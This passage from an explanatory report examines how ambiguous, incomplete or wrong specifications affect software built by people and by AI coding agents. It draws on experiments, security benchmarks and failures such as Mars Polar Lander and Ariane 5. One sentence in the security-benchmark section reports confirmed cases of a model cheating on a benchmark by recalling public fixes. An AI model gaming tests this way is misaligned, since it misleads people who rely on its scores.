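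De Bruijn and Dekkers attribute their finding to how the contractor worked. It distrusted the document from the start, held workshops with the customer to clarify the requirements (budgeted at 180 hours) and wrote an elaborate design. The researchers suspect that ambiguity would do more harm in a document that looks good, because developers would be less inclined to question it. They also expect more harm where organisational or political obstacles make communication difficult, but they tested neither idea.

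### Passive sentences and unclear pronouns

In 2014, Femmer, Kučera and Vetrò tested the common advice to avoid the passive voice in requirements. For example, "if the settings are changed" omits who changes them, unlike "if an administrator changes the settings." Fifteen participants, nearly all university students, drew a diagram for each of seven one-sentence requirements, showing the people and things involved and how they were linked. Seven participants read active sentences and eight read passive ones.

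Over the seven diagrams, the passive group left out an average of 7.88 links and the active group 4.14 (p = 0.02). The effect was large, with a Cliff's delta of 0.75, where 0 means neither group tended to miss more links and 1 means everyone in the passive group missed more than everyone in the active group. The groups did not differ significantly in how many people or things they left out.

*A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements* (Frattini, Fucci and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data and found a much weaker effect. Some of the missing links followed from other mistakes, because a participant who left an object out of the diagram also lost every link to it. Once the analysis allowed for this and for differences in skill, passive voice still seemed slightly harmful, but the data were also compatible with no effect. A possible reason comes from an earlier study by Krisch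 and Houdek in the car industry, where experts judged most passive requirements unproblematic because the surrounding text supplied the missing information. *Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses* (2024) concludes from three experimental studies and reanalyses that passive voice makes such diagrams slightly less complete.

Ambiguous pronouns do more harm. *Applying Bayesian Data Analysis* reports an experiment in which 25 people from universities and industry each drew diagrams for four sentences. One sentence had no planned defect, one was passive, one had an ambiguous pronoun and one had both defects. The sentence with both defects required the JSON-LD file format for every research object and added that the object is "stored in a document database if it contains a CC license". Here "it" means the research object, but grammatically it could also refer to the format or the database.

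Frattini and colleagues built a statistical model from the results and used it to generate thousands of predictions. A sentence with an ambiguous pronoun led to more wrong links than a sentence without defects in 44.6% of the predictions, and to fewer in 5.2%. Passive voice made almost no difference, with figures of 11.5% and 10.5%. A conventional test also found that ambiguous pronouns had a large effect on wrong links (effect size 0.85). In an older experiment that they cite, students who translated requirements into a more formal notation misread 20% to 37% of the ambiguous pronouns.

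These results are consistent with the Dutch case, because people may misread ambiguous sentences quite often and then correct most of their mistakes before the software is finished. Participants in the experiments worked from isolated sentences without the authors there to explain them, and the researchers counted mistakes straight away. The Dutch contractor had more than a year, a whole document and a customer who attended workshops.

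### What protects human readers

*Requirements Quality Research* (Frattini, Montgomery and colleagues, 2023) proposes a theory that the harm done by a defect in a requirement depends on who uses the text and under what circumstances. In the paper's invented example, a request for a feature omits who will use the feature. The customer means the receptionist, but the developer assumes the patient. The mistake may come out in casual conversation if everyone involved shares an office, but it is more likely to go unnoticed in a company spread across the world.

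Knowledge of the field may also help. In the pronoun experiment, participants who knew more about one of the subject areas seemed less likely to make wrong connections, but the data were too limited to establish this.

A coding agent can resolve some ambiguities itself. It has broad general knowledge and can read the whole specification and the existing code in minutes, often finding the sentence that settles a doubt. But in Lahiri's account, a human developer would use domain knowledge and conversation to decide what "remove duplicates" means, while a model relies on statistical patterns in its training data, which contain nothing about what this particular user wants. Conversation helps only if the agent asks or the user happens to mention the point.

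People who approve specifications written by agents may also lack the distrust that helped the Dutch contractor, and so have little reason to call a workshop. Agents write fluent, well-organised specifications with numbered criteria, the kind of document that de Bruijn and Dekkers expected to create false confidence.

On the other hand, an agent's draft can reveal a misreading. If the agent expands "remove duplicates" into "keep the first copy of each number and delete later ones", the person who wanted [1,3,4] can correct the mistake before any code exists. This works only if the draft is more explicit than the prompt. If it just repeats "remove duplicates", the person and the agent can continue to interpret the phrase differently.

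Rewriting requirements to remove ambiguity is possible, but it takes work. De Bruijn and Dekkers rewrote five ambiguous requirements in about half a day, increasing their average length from 25 words to 46. The professionals then agreed on the meaning of four. The fifth contained a vague word that the researchers could have replaced only by prescribing a particular solution, which the customer had not asked for. The researchers did not check whether the new versions expressed what the customer wanted. An agent could do the rewriting in seconds, but that check would still require the customer.

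### Code from ambiguous requirements

Yang and colleagues tested how ambiguity affects generated code using 1,304 small Python tasks from two public benchmarks. A language model rewrote each task in four ways, introducing a lexical, syntactic or semantic ambiguity or a vague expression. People checked about a quarter of these versions individually. Six models released between March 2023 and January 2025 then wrote five programs for every version, and the researchers ran the original tasks' tests on them.

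Ambiguous wording lowered the share of correct programs by an average of 7.22 percentage points. The largest drop, 32.35 points, was for GPT-4, the oldest of the models. GPT-4 lost between 27 and 32 points on one benchmark's tasks, whatever the kind of ambiguity, but between 4 and 13 on the other's, so something besides the wording may have affected its results. Without GPT-4, the average drop in the published results is only about 4 points. DeepSeek-R1, the newest model in the comparison, also lost about 4.

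Fang and colleagues tested newer models on harder problems. Two doctoral students took 419 programming problems and deleted one to three necessary pieces of information from each, such as what a symbol means or how to break a tie. The models could ask questions before writing code, but most asked too few. The table shows the percentage of problems the models solved on the first attempt.

| Model | Complete text | Ambiguous text | Drop in points |
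|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 27.2 | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8 | 38.2 | 10.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning | 50.0 | 34.3 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8 | 29.8 | 14.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0 | 39.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.5 | 27.7 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 52.5 | 41.1 | 11.4 |

GPT-5 solved far more problems than GPT-4o, but both lost about 22% of their successes when the text left out information. When Fang and colleagues supplied that information, the success rates returned almost to their level with the complete text.

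The students created ambiguity by deleting information, so this experiment is partly about omission. Some of the failures are ordinary coding errors. In one example, the problem asks for the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string, and the students removed only a sample showing that ABC should become ABCBA. The sample had helped the model avoid a mistake. Without it, the model's program turned ABC into ABCCBA, which is a palindrome but not the shortest. The text still asked for the shortest, so this code violates the specification, and an ordinary test would catch it.

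Neither experiment shows how much harm ambiguity does in a real project. The tests accept only the original reading, so they count a program that follows another sensible reading as wrong, which can make the drops too large. But Fang and colleagues point out that models may have seen the original problems in training and recalled the missing details, which would make the drops too small. Both studies gave small, self-contained tasks to models without the tools a coding agent could use to look for clues in existing code. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, but greater coding skill helps little if only the user knows the answer.

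The drops are modest partly because models often guess the intended meaning. But if an agent interprets nine out of ten ambiguous sentences correctly, the person supervising it gets used to not checking and may miss the mistake in the tenth, which looks no different from the others.

### Comparing several programs

Because agents can produce code with little effort, they can write several programs from the same sentence and run them on the same inputs to find ambiguities that human readers overlook. If one program returns [1,2,3,4] for [1,2,3,2,4] and another returns [1,3,4], a person can say which is right without reading code or knowing what kind of ambiguity caused the difference.

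TiCoder, a research system that Lahiri describes, generates candidate programs and looks for inputs for which their outputs differ. It then asks the user whether a possible output is correct. For a request to find the elements that two lists share, it might ask whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. If the user says no, the system discards the programs that return repeated elements. In a small study of 15 professional developers working on benchmark problems, the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with this help.

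*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies the same idea to logical formulas. A language model translated each of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine into logic five times, and a solver checked whether the versions were equivalent. The check flagged 12 requirements. Two of the 64 requirements gave thresholds for detecting air, one for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and one for "200 to 400 mL/min", so it is unclear which threshold applies at exactly 200. After an automated clarification step, all the versions agreed. This shows that the new wording is precise, but the versions would also have agreed if the clarification had put 200 in the wrong range.

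Disagreement between programs is an imperfect sign of ambiguity, since programs also differ when one of them has a bug. Yang and colleagues counted how often two programs for the same task gave different test results. For DeepSeek-V3, on one set of tasks, the share of pairs that differed rose from 7% with clear wording to 17% with ambiguous wording. When they compared programs by different models on a harder set, it rose only from 51% to 57%, so disagreement there was weak evidence of ambiguity. They still advise developers to treat large differences as a warning. That seems sensible, and probably works better than asking a model whether a requirement is ambiguous. When they asked Claude 3.5, it flagged nearly all the ambiguous versions but also nearly all the clear ones.

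The more serious weakness is that programs can agree on the wrong reading. In the DeepSeek-V3 figures, 83% of the pairs of programs gave identical test results despite the ambiguous wording. Some of these pairs may have differed on untested inputs, but in others both programs presumably followed the same reading.

A simple calculation shows how easily this happens. Suppose that a model chooses the less common reading with probability q each time, independently of its other attempts. The chance that n programs all follow the same reading is

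(1 − q)<sup>n</sup> + q<sup>n</sup>.

If q is 30%, five programs will all agree only 17% of the time, so the method usually finds the ambiguity. If q is 5%, five programs agree 77% of the time, and even 20 programs agree 36% of the time. If the model never chooses the less common reading, generating more programs won't reveal the ambiguity. Using a different model helps only if it tends to choose differently, and models trained on much the same public code may well all tend to keep one copy of each number.

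The method therefore works best on sentences that models interpret in different ways, and it fails when every model settles on the same interpretation but the user meant something else. This is subconscious disambiguation again, with programs instead of readers. TiCoder would have no basis for a question to the user, because its candidate programs would behave the same on every input.

A person can catch a misreading that every program shares by writing down the expected result for a few inputs before seeing what the programs return. For example, someone who writes that [1,2,3,2,4] should give [1,3,4] will notice the misreading when the programs all return [1,2,3,4]. But they have to think of testing a list with a repeated number.

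## Why do security, performance and other quality requirements go missing?

An expected output such as [1,3,4] specifies what a program should return for one input, but not how long the program may take, how many people can use it at once or who may see the result. Those are quality requirements, which describe how well or how safely software should work. Engineers often call them non-functional requirements, as opposed to functional requirements, which state what the software does. Code can pass every functional test and still be slow or easy to attack. Since 2025, several groups have measured how often AI models write such code.

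### The border with functional requirements

Engineers disagree about where quality requirements end and functional ones begin, partly because the answer depends on how much detail the writer gives. For example, "Invoices must stay confidential" looks like a quality requirement, while "The server refuses any request for another customer's invoice" looks functional because it describes behaviour. Yet the second requirement covers most of what confidentiality means for the invoice company.

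Quality requirements and functional requirements can overlap a great deal. Kuchta's 2016 paper, *Completeness and Consistency of the System Requirement Specification*, began with a specification for an online supermarket that had 69 functional requirements and no quality requirements. Kuchta then wrote 36 quality requirements. For reliability, this meant considering breakdowns and other critical situations and adding a functional requirement to prevent or repair each one, which produced 99 new functional requirements. Kuchta later checked for goals and problems that the document didn't address, and added another 30. The inventor of the method wrote this one sample document for the study, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But it suggests that a specification without quality requirements can also lack many ordinary functions.

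A requirement also needs enough detail to be tested. Nobody can write a test for "must stay confidential" until someone decides who may read what. After that, a test can check whether the server refuses requests from anyone else.

### Why people leave them out

Quality requirements usually apply to many features at once, but people tend to write specifications one feature at a time. Agile teams, which build software in short rounds with little documentation, mostly use "user stories" of the form "As a customer, I want to download past invoices so that I can do my accounts." The format has a place for the role, the feature and the reason, but none for a speed requirement or an access rule. *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2020) cites a literature review by Alsaqaf and colleagues that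 lists this problem among 12 challenges for quality requirements in agile projects. It also cites a study of 16 organisations by Ramesh and colleagues, which found that agile practices led teams to neglect quality requirements.

Often nobody on the team is responsible for quality requirements. According to Villamizar and colleagues, most agile teams have no security expert, so security falls at best to the developers and the product owner, who decides what the team builds and is often the only source of its requirements. Both often lack the necessary security knowledge. In spec-driven development, the person who writes the prompt may lack it too and have no team to consult.

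Security is also hard to put into measurable terms. People think of security requirements as bad things to prevent, and it is difficult to measure something that should never happen (Haley and colleagues, summarised by Villamizar and colleagues). A customer can see that a download button works, but not whether the software has turned away an intruder or let one in.

Finally, people leave out whatever they regard as professional routine. A company that orders a login page will rarely think to ask the developer to protect the stored passwords. It was never safe to assume that human programmers would meet such unstated requirements. Two of the benchmarks described below take most or all of their tasks from real projects in which people wrote a working feature with a security hole and had to fix the hole later.

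### Making "fast" checkable

Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, write that a colleague asked to make a query "fast" will probably want to know how fast, under what workload and how anyone will check the result. A coding agent may fill in its own assumptions instead. They quote a better requirement from a public repository: network operators must get query results within 5 seconds on networks of up to 500 devices. This gives a time limit and a load, but it doesn't specify whether every query must meet the limit or how to measure the time.

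For the invoice company, a fuller version might be:

*While 2,000 customers are downloading invoices at the same time, 99% of downloads finish within 3 seconds, measured in the customer's browser from the click to the end of the file, over a one-hour test.*

The requirement uses a percentage because an average can hide slow downloads. Suppose that out of 1,000 downloads, 980 take one second and 20 take a minute. The average is 2.18 seconds, so the software would pass a test for an average below 3 seconds despite the 20 slow downloads. It would also pass if the requirement were that 95% of downloads finish within 3 seconds, but it would fail at 99%. Where the time is measured also matters, because a clock on the server might stop before a slow connection has delivered the file.

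An agent can draft such a sentence and build the test for it, but the number 2,000 has to come from the company's own records of the first working day of the month. If somebody guesses 200, the test will pass and the downloads may still break off.

Writing better specifications in general doesn't seem to take care of security. Claudino and colleagues scored the specifications of 114 public projects for qualities such as clarity and completeness. In the top third of projects, 11.8% of recorded code changes were bug fixes, compared with 20.4% in the bottom third. Their results for the density of security vulnerabilities, however, were mixed. (The better-specified projects also had about four times as many contributors, so even the difference in bug fixes may have other causes.)

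### Code that works and is insecure

Researchers measure the gap between working code and secure code by running two sets of tests on the same program, one that checks whether it works and one that attacks it. *BaxBench* (Vero et al., 2025) did this for backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. The best model of the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct code for 62% of the tasks. On average, the researchers could break into about half of the correct programs each model produced.

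Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, applied the test to coding agents working in existing projects. They found vulnerabilities that open-source developers had fixed, went back to the version before each fix, removed the whole affected feature and asked an agent to rewrite it. The description covered only what the feature should do. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 such tasks. The agent that wrote the most working code, SWE-agent with the model Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%.

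One of its failures involves a security flaw that a customer would be very unlikely to mention. The agent had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a widely used framework for websites. Some accounts have no usable password, and the agent's code rejected logins to those accounts immediately. Django takes longer to refuse a username that doesn't exist, so an attacker who times the refusals can find out which usernames are real and use them for spam or for trying stolen passwords. The secure version performs a pretend check so that both refusals take about the same time. Security here requires the code to be slower than it could be, so an agent that tidies it up for speed would make it insecure.

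Endor Labs, which sells a security tool for coding agents, maintains an extended version of SusVibes with 200 tasks. The table combines results from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* with those that Compagna (2026) and Endor Labs published in September 2026. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

| Agent and model | Works (%) | Works and is secure (%) | Works but is insecure (%) |
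|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3 | 7.8 | 47.5 |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9 | 24.0 | 60.9 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6 | 20.1 | 47.5 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7 | 32.4 | 41.3 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1 | 34.1 | 48.0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2 | 37.4 | 49.8 |

Among programs that pass the functional tests, the insecure share fell from 86% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 57% for Claude Fable 5.1. But a supervisor who accepts every program that passes would accept insecure code on about half of all tasks with either model. This is because newer agents write far fewer programs that fail the functional tests, so the tests filter out fewer insecure programs than they used to.

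The secure half of the agent's changes looks no different on the surface from the insecure half. Haynes (2026) points out in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that a reviewer has to read all the changes to find out which are secure.

These percentages don't apply to ordinary software. Every task in SusVibes is one that a human programmer got wrong, so the benchmark collects places where mistakes are easy to make. The repairs are also public, so models may have seen them in training. Endor Labs confirmed 17 cases of cheating in its test of Claude Fable 5.1, and in 16 of them the model recalled a repair from training.

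Models score better on benchmarks with simpler tasks, but there is still a gap between how often their code works and how often it is also secure. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) had 32 models complete single functions, 100 times for each of 119 tasks, from descriptions that did not mention security. Among the newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All seven model families had narrowed the gap on at least one measure over three generations, but none had closed it.

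The security company Veracode also gives models ordinary coding requests without security instructions and checks the results for four kinds of flaw. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the average pass rate rose from 56% to 62% in the October 2026 edition, and that the best models reached 73%. The models passed over 80% of the tests for weak cryptography and for attacks through database queries. They passed 18% of the tests for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run a malicious script in another visitor's browser.

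### Rules that only the owner knows

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability appears in three tasks, which require the agent to fill in a function, write a whole file or rebuild a larger part of the project. The specifications give detailed functional requirements but deliberately don't mention security. Six agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on 25.1%.

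The researchers then grouped the vulnerabilities by what a programmer has to do to prevent them. The table gives the average share of working and secure solutions across the six agents for some of these groups.

| Type of weakness | What the code must do | Working and secure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Stay within the memory set aside for the data | 34.3 |
| Injection | Stop input from being run as a command | 23.9 |
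| Access control | Check who may perform an action | 18.3 |
| Input validation | Reject unacceptable input | 14.6 |
| Server-side request forgery | Refuse to contact forbidden addresses | 2.4 |
| Information exposure | Withhold data the user should not see | 0.7 |

A good programmer checks memory limits without being asked, and the check looks much the same in any program. But to withhold data, the programmer first has to know which data is sensitive and who may see it. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents secure code as a side effect of writing it well, and that they do poorly where the defence is a policy the specification never states. The invoice company's rule that customers may see only their own invoices is such a policy. Every agent did badly on the last two rows, though the exact figures are uncertain because those rows cover only 15 of the 150 vulnerabilities.

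A program can meet its specification and still be insecure, even when no hidden policy is involved. In one task, an application lets users upload an archive of files in YAML, a text format for structured data, and the specification required that each file be "parsed as YAML into a mapping". The agent Kimi-K3 read eleven related files, wrote 207 lines of code and tested them with 33 checks of its own. Its program passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests because it used a standard loading function that lets the uploaded text create arbitrary objects inside the program, which attackers can exploit. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe version of the same function, and their programs passed all the tests. All three programs met the specification, so checking conformance to it could not reveal which one was insecure.

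Such flaws also occur outside benchmarks. Wu and colleagues cite reports of agent-written code that had broken authentication or stored secret access keys in plain text. Attackers exploited some of these flaws.

### Code that works and is slow

There is less evidence on speed. Santos de Moura and colleagues found one way in which the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek do worse than earlier ones. Several tasks involve searching a text for something the user supplies. Earlier models wrote a plain search. The newest ones write code that treats the user's input as a regular expression, a pattern written in a small language for describing text. This makes the search more powerful, but certain patterns force the computer to try an enormous number of combinations. An attacker who supplies both the pattern and the text can therefore keep the server too busy for anyone else to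 use. With an ordinary search term, the program answers at once, so the functional test passes.

Wu and colleagues had security experts examine 20 failed attempts by each agent. The experts often found that Qwen3.8-Max's programs froze or became extremely slow, and the running time of some grew with the square of the amount of data. If such a program takes a hundredth of a second to display 100 entries, it takes 100 seconds to display 10,000, because 100 times as many entries take 10,000 times as long. A test with 100 entries would not reveal this problem, so a performance requirement needs to state how much data the program must handle as well as how long it may take.

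### What a security reminder changes

Agents that leave out defences nobody mentioned might include them if asked. Wu and colleagues repeated their experiment with four of the agents, adding to every task one sentence that asked for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder (%) | With reminder (%) | Change in working code (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
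| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7 | 46.2 | −1.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3 | 38.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0 | 37.6 | +2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0 | 19.1 | −3.2 |

For three of the four models, one sentence asking for secure code helped about as much as a generation or two of model development has on SusVibes. These models could evidently apply many defences that they had not been using. Adding such a sentence takes almost no effort, and there is no good reason to leave it out. Still, more than half of the tasks remained unsolved or insecure, and the scores for information exposure and server-side request forgery stayed near the bottom. A request for secure code does not specify which data the owner considers private.

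The earlier results from SusVibes are less encouraging, because Zhao and colleagues had included a general security reminder from the start. When they also told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness each task involved, the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the agent instead had to pick the likely weaknesses from a list before it began, that share was 14.5%, but the share of working solutions fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the agent concentrated on security and neglected other requirements. It picked about seven types of weakness per task, when on average only one was relevant, and still often missed the right one. Claude 4 Sonnet is much older than the models in the later experiment, which may explain most of the difference between the two sets of results.

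Neither study tested specifications that state the exact rule, as a careful specification would. An agent can implement "a customer can read only invoices issued to that customer", and a tester can check it, whereas "avoid information exposure" only names a danger. Agents would probably follow exact rules far more reliably, given how well they implement stated functions, but someone would still have to notice when a rule is missing from the specification.

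### Helping readers notice what is absent

Villamizar and colleagues tested a way of doing this. They started with 15 basic security requirements from OWASP, a community that publishes free guidance on web security. A program picks out the verb and certain nouns from a user story and looks them up in a table of keywords. For "I want to be able to export my personal information", it finds "export", which the table links to confidentiality. It then produces a form with the five OWASP requirements on confidentiality, each in its own row, and a question about each type of defect. To find omissions, the reader compares the specification with every row and marks any requirement it does not cover. In this example, the specification omits two requirements, one on keeping each user's session separate and one on encrypting sensitive data in transit.

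The experiment involved 56 computer science students in Rio de Janeiro, most of them undergraduates who knew little about security. They had up to an hour to inspect two user stories with their security specifications, into which the researchers had put 14 defects, four of them omissions. In the first two trials, one group used the tailored form and the other had only the OWASP list and the definitions of the defect types. In the third trial, the comparison group had the list plus a perspective-based method by Carver and colleagues, which asks readers to take on a role, such as an attacker.

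| Method | Omissions found (%) | Ambiguities found (%) | All defects found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP list only | 23.2 | 25.8 | 23 |
| Perspective-based method and OWASP list | 32.8 | 29.5 | 40 |
| Tailored form | 92.4 | 45.2 | 60 |

Villamizar and colleagues give 32.2% instead of 32.8% in their text. The 92.4% looks too high for the experiment as a whole. Students who used the form found 97 of a possible 112 omissions, or 87%, according to the paper's list of individual results. In the third trial, the only one that directly compared the form with the perspective-based method, they found 75% and the other group found 32%. The researchers also excluded four students who found fewer than two defects, three of them from the groups with only the list. The ranking stays the same despite these problems, and the difference is still very large.

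All the groups had the same list, so the advantage came from how the readers used it. A reader with a general list has to decide which items matter for this user story, remember them while reading, and notice when the text leaves one out. The form instead gives the reader a sentence to compare with the text for each thing that might be missing, which makes an omission as visible as a wrong statement. This would also explain why the form helped much less with ambiguity, where the problem sentence is already on the page and the reader sees only one of its meanings.

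However, the method can't catch the omission of a rule that nobody thought to include in the form. Readers found the omissions so easily because the missing requirements were on the OWASP list. A row can still prompt a reader to ask about a rule it doesn't spell out. In the invoice specification, the row on protecting data from "unauthorized observation" would lead a reader to ask who is authorised, which only the company could answer. The study was also small, with only four omissions. Its readers were novices, and the researchers were testing their own method.

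An agent could produce such forms for every specification in seconds, and use a much longer list. But if it also filled them in, the person would lose the moment when they are most likely to remember a rule.

### Standing requirements

Since many quality requirements apply to every feature, an organisation can write them down once and attach them to every specification. GitHub's Spec Kit provides a file called the constitution for a project's lasting rules, and most coding agents read a file of general instructions before they start. Standing requirements address several of the reasons people forget quality requirements. They don't depend on the format of a user story, a security expert can write them for teams without one, and one person can be responsible for keeping them correct.

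Rules that cover every feature have to be specific to be of much use. "All data must be secure" restates Wu and colleagues' reminder, and agents that received that reminder still exposed private information. "Every request for a customer's record must check that the record belongs to the signed-in customer" is better, and the company can add a standard test in which one customer tries to open another's records. A rule for all features will still have exceptions. An accountant who works for three of the company's customers may need to see all three customers' invoices, and someone has to decide whether to allow it when the feature comes up.

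A mistake in a standing list can also affect every system built from it. The list in Villamizar and colleagues' study includes a requirement for strong encryption and gives DES as an example, though specialists cracked DES by brute force in 1998. Any agent that followed this example would meet the requirement as written but leave the data badly protected.

Existing code can also lead agents away from the listed requirements. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) finds that agents reproduce vulnerabilities from the surrounding code in the code they write. An organisation that introduces standing requirements for an old system may therefore have to repair the old code first, or agents will keep imitating it.

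Where possible, it is safer to build the rule into the tools that programs have to use. For example, many websites give each signed-in user a digital token, and the program has to verify the token's signature with the right algorithm. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that 73% of working programs in Go and 71% in C did this insecurely, compared with only 4% in Python. The usual Python library can't read a token until the programmer has specified which algorithm to accept, so nearly all the models specified it. The invoice company could similarly give agents a single function for fetching invoices that requires the signed-in customer's identity, and block every other route to the database. An agent could then build the download page from the original one-sentence specification without letting customers read each other's invoices.

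## What if the specification is clear but wrong about the world, or out of date?

A function that fetches invoices only for the signed-in customer keeps them private as long as the person who signed in is that customer. A bookkeeper who leaves the firm but still knows its shared password can read the invoices, even though the specification is clear and the code follows it exactly. The specification relies on the false domain assumption that only authorised people know the password.

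Tests rarely reveal a false assumption about the world (a false W in the condition W, S ⊢ R), because whoever writes them tends to build the same assumption into the test data. For example, a test for the invoice function creates one user with one password and never changes that user's job.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander began its descent to Mars on 3 December 1999 and never made contact again. In its March 2000 report, *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, a Jet Propulsion Laboratory review board judged it likely that the software switched off the descent engines about 40 metres above the ground.

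The lander had three legs, which unfolded about 1,500 metres up while it still hung from its parachute. A magnetic sensor in each leg signalled when the foot touched the surface. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over, so the software read every sensor 100 times a second and treated two touchdown readings in a row as a landing.

Unfolding a leg also jolts its sensor, which then gives a brief false signal. In tests the signal typically lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds. With a reading every 10 milliseconds, a signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produces two touchdown readings in a row, and one of 10 to 20 milliseconds sometimes does.

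After two such readings, the software stored a touchdown for that leg and never erased it. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the radar enabled the engine shutdown. The software first checked for broken sensors by looking for any that still showed touchdown. The legs had stopped shaking by then, so every sensor passed. Because a touchdown was already stored, the software cut the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 80 kilometres an hour.

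A sentence in the system-level document could have prevented this. It said that use of the sensor data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface", a height that engineers later changed to 40 metres. They copied the passage into the software specification but left this sentence out. It was also missing from the list of requirements for system testing, so nobody tested it.

The code met the remaining specification. It read the sensors at the right rate, marked as bad any sensor that still showed touchdown at 40 metres, and reported a landing after two consecutive touchdown readings from a good sensor. The specification put no limit on when those two readings could occur, so it was safe only if a healthy sensor never signalled touchdown in the air, and that domain assumption was false.

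Restoring the lost sentence might not have been enough. A programmer could have taken "use" to mean acting on the data, and the faulty software already met that requirement because it took no action before 40 metres. The sentence was meant to protect the lander from false signals but did not mention them. If it had, a programmer would have known to discard the earlier readings. The software for the next lander, planned for 2001, discards them with one added line.

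Some people on the project knew about the false signal, which had shown up in a leg test on 16 June 1997. Two weeks after the test, the software team went through the touchdown code line by line. The engineer responsible for the sensor was not at that meeting, and those who were there did not know about the signal.

The lander sent no data during its descent, so this explanation remains unconfirmed. JPL later unfolded the 2001 lander's legs twice in Mars-like cold, and both times at least one false signal would have stopped the engines. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* describes the evidence as compelling but says nobody can rule out other causes.

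NASA had lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, a few months earlier. According to *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, the contractor supplied navigation data in English units when the specification called for metric ones. Checking that data against the specification could have caught the error, but the same kind of check would have passed on the Polar Lander.

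### Assumptions that used to be true

The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in June 1996 because of an assumption that had held for Ariane 4. Its guidance units reused Ariane 4 software that converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold numbers above 32,767. The programmers had left this conversion unprotected because the value could not get that large on Ariane 4's flight path.

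Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster. About 37 seconds after main engine ignition, the value exceeded the limit in a calculation that was not needed after lift-off, and the backup unit and the active unit shut down almost together. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to one side. The rocket veered off course and broke up. According to the official inquiry board, the specification for the guidance unit did not include Ariane 5's trajectory. Testers working from that specification therefore had no reason to try the speeds at which the software failed.

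This is the same failure as in Easterbrook's password door example, but in a care home instead of an office. Such failures are easy to miss when software is reused, because years of success in the old setting can look like proof that the software is sound in any setting. Coding agents often extend existing code, whose assumptions may not appear in any document that they or their supervisors read.

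Sometimes people know about an assumption and accept the risk. The two small Deep Space 2 probes travelled with the Polar Lander and were meant to bury themselves in Martian soil. Neither made contact after its release. JPL's board considered it plausible that they hit ice or another hard surface and bounced, but it also found three other plausible explanations. The project had neither designed nor tested the probes for ice because its engineers thought such an impact unlikely, which may have been a reasonable judgement.

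### Where failures begin

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of these, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo were safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. The most common sources were differences between the documented requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and misunderstandings about how the software interacts with the rest of the system. Such misunderstandings are often false domain assumptions.

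The engineers caught these errors before launch, so testing can expose a false assumption. Integration testing can do this because it connects the software to other parts of the real system, which may behave in ways that nobody wrote down. A coding agent that tests a program against data it has made up will not discover that behavior.

*Out of control* (2003), by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reviews 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the share of incidents by primary cause. The incident counts in the last column are calculated from those percentages.

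| Primary cause | Share (%) | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44 | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20 | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15 | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15 | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6 | 2 |

Design and implementation errors, which probably include most cases of code violating its specification, account for about one incident in seven. These shares may not hold for control systems in general, because the sample is small and HSE used its case studies to show that straightforward precautions could have prevented such failures. The analysis also dates from 1995 and covers whole control systems, not just software. Its "inadequate specification" category does not separate omissions from false assumptions.

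### Building reveals what people want

Changes after commissioning, the second-largest group in HSE's review, suggest that a specification can also be right when people approve it and become wrong later. Another can seem right only because nobody has yet seen its consequences.

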